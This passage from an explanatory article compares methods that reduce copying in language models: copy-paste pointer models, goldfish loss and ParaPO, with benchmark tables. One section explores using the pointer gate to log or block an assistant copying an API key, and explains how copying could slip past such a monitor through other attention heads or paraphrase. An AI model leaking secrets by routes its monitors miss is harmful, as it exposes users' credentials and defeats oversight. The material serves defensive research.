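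Godey and Artzi also compared models with full attention and models with a *sliding window*, whose attention heads can read only the last 256 tokens. All of them have 1.7 billion parameters:

| Test | Full attention | Full attention and pointer | Sliding window | Sliding window and pointer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 28.9% | 33.1% | 18.6% | 25.2% |
| Writing short programs (HumanEval) | 20.4% | 21.1% | 15.4% | 19.2% |
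| Finding a seven-digit number in filler text | 49.7% | 54.8% | 14.3% | 99.4% |

A mathematics problem counts as solved if at least one of four attempts is right, and a programming problem if at least one of ten is. The number could be up to 64,000 tokens back, although the models had trained on contexts of 4,096 tokens. The pointer didn't always help. On a second programming test, a model that mixed full attention with sliding windows scored 17.4% with the pointer and 19.0% without it.

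Better copying explains only part of these gains. In training, an error signal travels from the output back into the rest of the model, and the usual output layer removes over 99% of the signal's strength. The pointer gives the signal a second route. When Godey and Artzi blocked this route in a small model but kept the pointer, only about a quarter of the improvement in the model's predictions remained. Copy-paste models also got better at predicting tokens they had almost no chance of copying.

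### Could software watch the gate?

In an ordinary model, copying is spread over many attention heads and leaves no clear record. A copy-paste model has a gate that computes a number for copying at every token. Godey and Artzi note that the gate exposes the decision to copy, but they use it only to analyse their models. They didn't test whether it could help with security, so what follows is inference.

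Software could log two things for each token: where the pointer was looking, and how much of the token's probability came from it:

pointer's share = λ_t · p_copy(v) / p(v)

For `xK` in the example, this is 99.8%. A log entry could then record that the assistant copied a token of its reply from line 12 of the settings file. Software could also make copying a separate step, first using the output layer to choose a token and then running the pointer only if the choice was "copy". A security program could then intervene before the model copied anything. Godey and Artzi show that this two-step method gives exactly the same probabilities as the full formula.

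Blocking could also be selective. If the software has marked the positions that hold the API key, it can set the pointer's weights to zero at those positions only, so the assistant could still copy the commit hash. Closing the gate would be much cruder, because the model also copies variable names and quotations through it.

The rest of the model can still copy without the pointer. The output layer can produce any token, the models still have a few induction heads, and nothing in training discourages those heads from copying. If software blocked the pointer, they might write the key anyway, and the log would show no copying. A translation or paraphrase would also bypass the pointer, which can only reproduce exact tokens. A low gate value therefore can't prove that a model didn't copy.

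The objection is weaker for models with a sliding window. Without the pointer, the sliding-window model found the hidden number only when it was within the last 256 tokens. With the pointer, it found the number almost anywhere in the context. Blocking the pointer should therefore stop nearly all exact copying from further back, though the model could still copy the key if a tool printed it again within the window.

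Another of Godey and Artzi's experiments suggests a stronger design, in which documents are processed separately and the model can access them only through the pointer while it answers a question. With 500 irrelevant documents present, the model gave the exact answer 34–38% of the time. If an assistant could access a settings file only in this way, a secret in the file could reach the output only through the pointer, where software could block it. But the assistant would be worse at explaining or repairing the settings because it could no longer read the file in the usual way.

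It might also help to train the output layer with HAPAX, so that it learns not to copy, and let only the pointer learn from repeated pairs. No one seems to have tried this. The model that copied from the neighbouring position suggests that a model might still learn to copy in ways that bypass such a division.

### Goldfish loss: leaving gaps in every passage

Developers can also leave some tokens out of the training loss so that a model recalls less text from its weights. *Goldfish loss*, which Hans and colleagues introduced in 2024, leaves out a small share of the tokens in each training passage. It picks them using a calculation on the preceding tokens, so every exact copy of a passage has the same gaps. If the gaps changed each time, a model that saw the passage often enough would learn every token in it.

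To reproduce the passage later, the model has to guess each token that the loss skipped. Suppose the loss skips one token in 50, and the model guesses half of the skipped tokens correctly. A 500-token passage has about ten skipped tokens, so the model would reproduce all of it about once in 1,000 attempts (0.5^10).

Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, used a variant of this loss for Apertus, a pair of open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, both trained on 15 trillion tokens. They report that it suppressed word-for-word recall even of text the models had seen 128 times, without hurting performance on other tasks. Both models are far larger than any trained with HAPAX or a copy pointer.

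The same arithmetic suggests that goldfish loss would protect predictable text and short secrets less well. If a licence header is so predictable that the model fills 95% of the gaps correctly, it would still get ten gaps right 60% of the time. At one gap in 50 tokens, about two-thirds of 20-token keys would have no gap at all (0.98^20). Near-copies can also weaken the protection, because their gaps can fall in different places when the preceding tokens differ. The same licence might have different gaps in Python and C files, since the two languages mark comments differently.

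Goldfish loss should leave copying from context almost unchanged. It skips tokens regardless of whether they repeat earlier text, so most repeated tokens still reward the model for copying. The best evidence is a model that Şahin and colleagues trained with a loss that skipped nearly a third of tokens at random. It copied random sequences as well as the ordinary model did. An assistant trained with goldfish loss might fail to recite a licence from memory but still copy it perfectly from an open file.

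### ParaPO: preferring a paraphrase

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, reduced recall in models that had already been trained. They gave a model the first 64 tokens of a million web documents and kept the 16,000 passages whose next 32 tokens it reproduced most closely. A larger model wrote a paraphrase of each passage. They then trained the first model to prefer the paraphrase y to the memorized text x:

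loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − log(π(x) / π_ref(x)) ] )

Here π is the probability the model assigns during training, π_ref is the probability it assigned before this training, σ maps any number to the range 0 to 1, and β sets the strength of the effect. The loss falls as the paraphrase becomes more likely, or the memorized text less likely, than before this training.

On its own, ParaPO also damages quotation that users want. Llama-3.1-8B could recite the opening of 26.5% of a set of public-domain books and poems before the training, and only 1.5% after it. Chen and colleagues therefore made a version with a switch. During training, the system prompt was either "Copying: No", in which case the model learned to prefer the paraphrase, or "Copying: Yes", in which case it learned to prefer the original. They also mixed in general training data to preserve the model's other skills.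 The next table shows what this did to Tulu-3-8B, a model trained to follow instructions:

| Version | Web passages reproduced | Quotations recalled | Long overlaps in creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.9% | 28.0% | 8.7% |
| Original, told not to copy | 16.0% | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| ParaPO with "Copying: No" | 7.6% | 10.5% | 6.3% |
| ParaPO with "Copying: Yes" | 16.1% | 27.5% | 8.6% |

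The last column gives the share of 11-token runs in the model's stories, poems and speeches that also occur in a large collection of training text. Telling the original model not to copy lowered its recall of quotations by more than a third but barely changed its creative writing. The trained switch cut the reproduction of web passages by more than half, and setting it to "Yes" brought back almost all the quotations. But "Copying: No" also lowered the model's score on a test of helpful answers from 32.8 to 23.9.

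The figures for web passages and quotations can also leave out long copied fragments, because a passage counts as reproduced only if more than half of it appears in the right order. In Llama's stories, the share of 5-token runs found in the collection fell only from 99.0% to 98.4%, while the share of 11-token runs fell from 17.3% to 14.0%. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model starts to recite a text and then departs from it.

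The switch also shows that the memorized text is still in the weights, so anyone who can write "Copying: Yes" in the system prompt can get much of it back. Goldfish loss is safer in this respect, because it is meant to keep the model from learning the full passage. But developers have to use it from the start of training, while they can apply ParaPO to a finished model with only 16,000 pairs.

ParaPO probably has little effect on copying from context. Each training passage stood alone, with no earlier text for an induction head to copy from, so the training never rewarded or penalized copying from the prompt. "Copying: No" might also make a model less likely to repeat its context, since the instruction doesn't distinguish context from memorized training data, but Chen and colleagues didn't test this.

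### Comparing the four methods

| Method | What it reduces | What it spares | Largest model trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAPAX | Exact copying from context | Learning from examples when the answer isn't in the context | 2.8 billion parameters |
| Copy-paste models | Reliance on induction heads, but not copying itself | Exact copying, which improves | 1.7 billion |
| Goldfish loss | Word-for-word recall of long passages | General performance and, probably, copying from context | 70 billion |
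| ParaPO | Word-for-word recall | Quotation, if the switch allows it, and probably copying from context | 8 billion |

Most of the evidence on HAPAX comes from models with one billion parameters, and the larger model, used as a check, showed similar trends. Godey and Artzi also measured the speed of copy-paste models with 9 and 30 billion parameters, but didn't train them to completion. The pointer slowed training by less than 1% at those sizes, so the slowdown is unlikely to keep developers from trying it in larger models.

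HAPAX should need little extra compute in larger models, because it only changes which tokens count toward the training loss. Goldfish loss makes the same kind of change, and it was used to train Apertus at 70 billion parameters.
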